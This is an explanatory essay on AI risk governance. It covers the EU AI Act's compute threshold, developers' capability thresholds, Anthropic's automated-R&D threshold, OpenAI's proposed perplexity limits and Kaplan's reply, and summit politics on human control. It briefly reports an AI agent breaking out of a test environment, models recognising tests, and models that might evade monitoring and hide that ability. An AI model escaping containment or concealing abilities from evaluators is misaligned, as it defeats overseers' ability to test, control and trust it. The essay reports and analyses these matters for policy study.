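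Their agenda calls for field tests of AI's effects on jobs, misinformation and privacy, and has a separate section on loss of control. They also look for research that competitors would share out of self-interest, as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. One drawback is that the agenda leaves out policy. Researchers who follow it could measure how a lending program treats two groups of applicants, but somebody else would have to decide what the bank owes each group.

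The European Union has put the idea into law. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". Such models have abilities at or near the frontier and could do widespread harm to public health, security, basic rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

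Engineers often estimate that number as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion values on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold. A model three times as large, trained on the same text, takes about 1.8 × 10^25 and is above it. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold, for instance because it has very many users.

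Companies with models above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in 2025 commits its signatories to always considering four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination in hiring or lending mostly comes under a different part of the Act, which classifies systems by their use. A small program that screens job applicants can therefore face strict rules even though it is not AGI.

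| Document | What it covers | Present harms included | Long-term risks included | Mostly left to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Fraud, fake sexual images, unreliable advice | Biological weapons, loss of control | Bias, privacy, copyright, environment |
| Singapore Consensus | Technical research on general-purpose AI | Effects on jobs, misinformation and privacy | Dangerous abilities, loss of control | Law and policy |
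| EU rules on systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | Widespread harm to health, security or rights | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | Particular uses, such as hiring, which have separate rules |

The EU's approach is the most complete of the three because a single law covers both kinds of harm, with a different test for each. Its test for frontier models relies on the number of calculations, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. It becomes a worse guide as developers get more ability out of each calculation.

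### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a stated level of a dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. It works in four steps:

1. The developer chooses an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It decides how much of that ability would call for stronger safeguards, and what they would be.
3. It tests each new model and collects other evidence.
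4. If the model has reached the threshold, or the developer can't rule this out, the safeguards become compulsory.

The last step has affected model releases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework that year, and most of the commitments were voluntary.

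Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) released the third version on 24 February and described it as a voluntary way to reduce catastrophic risks. This version dropped an earlier commitment to pause development even if competitors carried on. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists what the company still promises to do regardless of its competitors:

| Threshold | What Anthropic promises |
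|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep at least its existing higher level of protection, including software that screens for dangerous content, limits on access and security controls |
| High-stakes sabotage by the model | Describe in detail what the model can do and how the company monitors it |
| Automated research and development | Pursue the relevant goals in a public safety plan |

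The third threshold differs from the other two because faster research doesn't hurt anyone by itself. But it can make the others less useful. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on a test of hacking, scores rise by 5 points a month, and new safeguards take four months to build. The company has them ready in time if it starts when a model scores 60. If AI then doubles the pace of research, scores rise by 10 points a month and reach 80 in two months, when the safeguards are only half built. To finish in time at that pace, the company would have needed to start at 40.

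Defining this threshold proved difficult. Version 3 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that the phrase could mean doubling either the rate at which AI's abilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. A company could double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled the rate of improvement. In the growth formula from Google DeepMind's safety plan, doubling research effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, so if λ is 0.5, twice the effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

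### Anthropic crosses its own line

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The evaluator METR reviewed the part about automated research after seeing a private version and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

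METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider study published on the same day, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were far from sure what it meant.

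Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe the matter to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the changes in its prospectus. In an earlier version, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in a document about its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it said it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. But in a new version of the prospectus the next day, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

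Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other where the research is heading. Acting on a forecast is sensible if safeguards take time to build, but it makes the decision harder to check, since no test result could show an outsider that Anthropic's forecast was right. The prospectus is somewhat better evidence than a blog post, because investors can sue a company that misleads them, though lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

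Greg Brockman's opinion that OpenAI had reached AGI required no one to do anything. Anthropic's announcement, by contrast, triggered a commitment, and an outside evaluator with access to private data had examined the same question. The commitment is modest, however, because at this threshold Anthropic has to pursue goals it set for itself and can continue to train more capable models while it does so.

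OpenAI now uses the word AGI in much the same way, as a name for its purpose. Its September 2026 post *Building standards for the next phase of AI* repeats that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company's first working goal is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways to keep people involved in AI's self-improvement.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

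One company's threshold does not restrain its competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that all leading laboratories would share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the technical suggestion first, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *People must remain in control of the future* gives reasons both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

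*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles in OpenAI's proposal. The limits can rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a laboratory should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. It says its own caution set it back in September, when it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a test environment.

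The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pre-training. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has n tokens, then

loss = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n) / n

perplexity = e^loss

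A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If this is a natural logarithm, the perplexity would be about 2.

Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence regardless of how much of the research AI does. He doesn't know what abilities will come next, and thinks today's tests may not measure them. He also expects models to become better at noticing when they are being tested. Companies would therefore agree not to cross a certain level until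 they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought.

Using perplexity avoids one of the main difficulties with AGI, because a company can calculate it without deciding which human abilities matter. But no perplexity score obviously corresponds to human ability, because people don't read by assigning probabilities to the next piece of a word. If society decided that AI should be at most twice as capable as people, nobody would know which score matched that limit.

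Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. The other treats it as four tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. A rule against perplexity below 3 would stop only the second model, although both predict the word equally well. Measuring the loss per letter would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on which texts to use.

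### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published the losses of Anthropic's own models in return. This was useful in itself, because laboratories rarely share such figures. But Kaplan thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

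The most important weakness of a limit on loss is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

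Kaplan also thinks that companies could evade the limit very easily, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the playful example of a model that never uses the letter "Z". A developer could surely make such a model extremely capable, but it would predict text badly whenever a "Z" came up, and so appear weaker than it was.

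The remaining drawback is that if a rule limits only pre-training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

A separate estimate, from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, suggests how much such a limit could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models whose pre-training had reached the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier for such models, with a likely range of 35% to 75% of the frontier's rate. A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers neatly to the leading companies' private models. The figure could also be too low if a limit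 were imposed, because companies would move money from pre-training into other methods.

Pachocki had already conceded several of these problems, including that laboratories are hard to compare and that progress also happens outside pre-training. Larsen and colleagues, who think that slowing AI down is urgent, conclude that even a simple freeze on perplexity for a few months would be good, though weaker than other proposals. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would be much better guides to danger than perplexity alone, but they are harder to measure, especially the ability to evade monitoring, because a model that has it might hide it.

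OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in the choice. On the simplest comparison, Anthropic would reach a limit on perplexity sooner because of how it divides words into tokens. That is a reason to have someone else do the measuring, but OpenAI did not say who would check compliance, what would happen to a company that broke the rules, or where the first limit should be.

### What thresholds miss

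Thresholds work well for harms that arise once a system gains a new ability, such as helping someone make a virus, which a company can test for directly. They work less well when a model behaves differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

Discrimination can occur at any level of capability. A simple lending program can discriminate as badly as an advanced one, and a more capable model may discriminate less. The number of people affected depends on how widely a program is used, not on its ability. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects one applicant in every 1,000 because of where they live. It harms 1,000 people if it screens a million applicants and 100,000 if it screens 100 million, but its test scores are the same in both cases.

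Effects on jobs and on people's independence of judgement build up as millions of people change how they work and think, and may take years to show. The international report covers both, but a company can't test for them in the week before a release. A threshold based on the number of users would work better here, and the EU comes close to one by letting the Commission consider how widely people use a model.

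Companies know that their frameworks leave these harms out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones the company considers important, and that its usage policy and its research on social effects deal with the others. OpenAI made a similar division in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the abilities covered by its thresholds and left political manipulation mainly to its rules for users.

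Specialised teams and rules are reasonable, but social effects get weaker commitments than weapons risks. Anthropic has promised certain protections if a model crosses a threshold for biological weapons, but it has made no comparable promise for when its researchers find that a model is making people worse at their jobs. A company that wanted to treat the two alike could say beforehand what finding about social effects would make it change or withdraw a product.

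### From safety to action to security

Governments have changed both what they discuss and how they measure it. The Bletchley declaration of November 2023 gave priority to the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI, including misuse and loss of control, but also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments still discussed safety, alongside innovation and inclusion, and 16 companies promised to publish thresholds for severe risks.

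Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. The French organisers put more emphasis on jobs, investment, culture and the environment. JD Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't go far enough on national security.

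India named its February 2026 summit the "AI Impact Summit". In a foreword to the Bengio and colleagues report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. He also asked for fair access to computing power and data. A country with little of either has reason to see exclusion from AI as a danger in itself, although narrower definitions of AI safety do not include it.

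Someone who cares mainly about extinction could see the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact" as a retreat, while someone who works on poverty could see it as an overdue correction. The change was also less complete than the names suggest, since the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley continued, and its focus narrowed towards frontier AI while the summits broadened.

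Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included testing for dangers to national security and helping American companies compete.

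Neither change removed the most severe risks from the institutes' work. The British institute still provides the secretariat for the international report, which has a section on loss of control. Bias was the topic most clearly dropped in Britain. The government apparently thought the institute needed a new name to make clear that bias was outside its remit, which is evidence against the idea that "safety" had become a word for remote catastrophes.

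OpenAI's AGI Readiness team had closed a few months earlier, in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised the company on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for increasingly capable AI. Brundage wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready. The company moved the other members to different teams.

A company can close a team with "AGI" in its name and still work on the dangers, as OpenAI did when it later held back Astra for safety tests. Those tests assess whether a model is safe to release. The closed team, Brundage's, also studied whether courts, schools and governments could cope with more advanced AI, and a company can more easily neglect that question when no team has it as its main job.

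### Human control

By late 2026 governments were again talking about losing control of AI. On 30 November, the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

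Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier that month. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

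The term "human control" has some of the same advantages as "general-purpose AI." Governments can support human control without agreeing on what AGI is or when it will come, and it matters to a soldier using a targeting program today as well as to people worried about superintelligence. But Bessent had military decisions in mind, while Burnham was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction.

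Human control over air strikes and over automated research needs different checks. An inspector can find out whether an officer approved an air strike, although the officer may have had only seconds to decide. It is much harder to tell whether people still direct a research programme in which AI writes the code, runs the experiments and summarises the results, because a manager might approve every step but understand very few of them.
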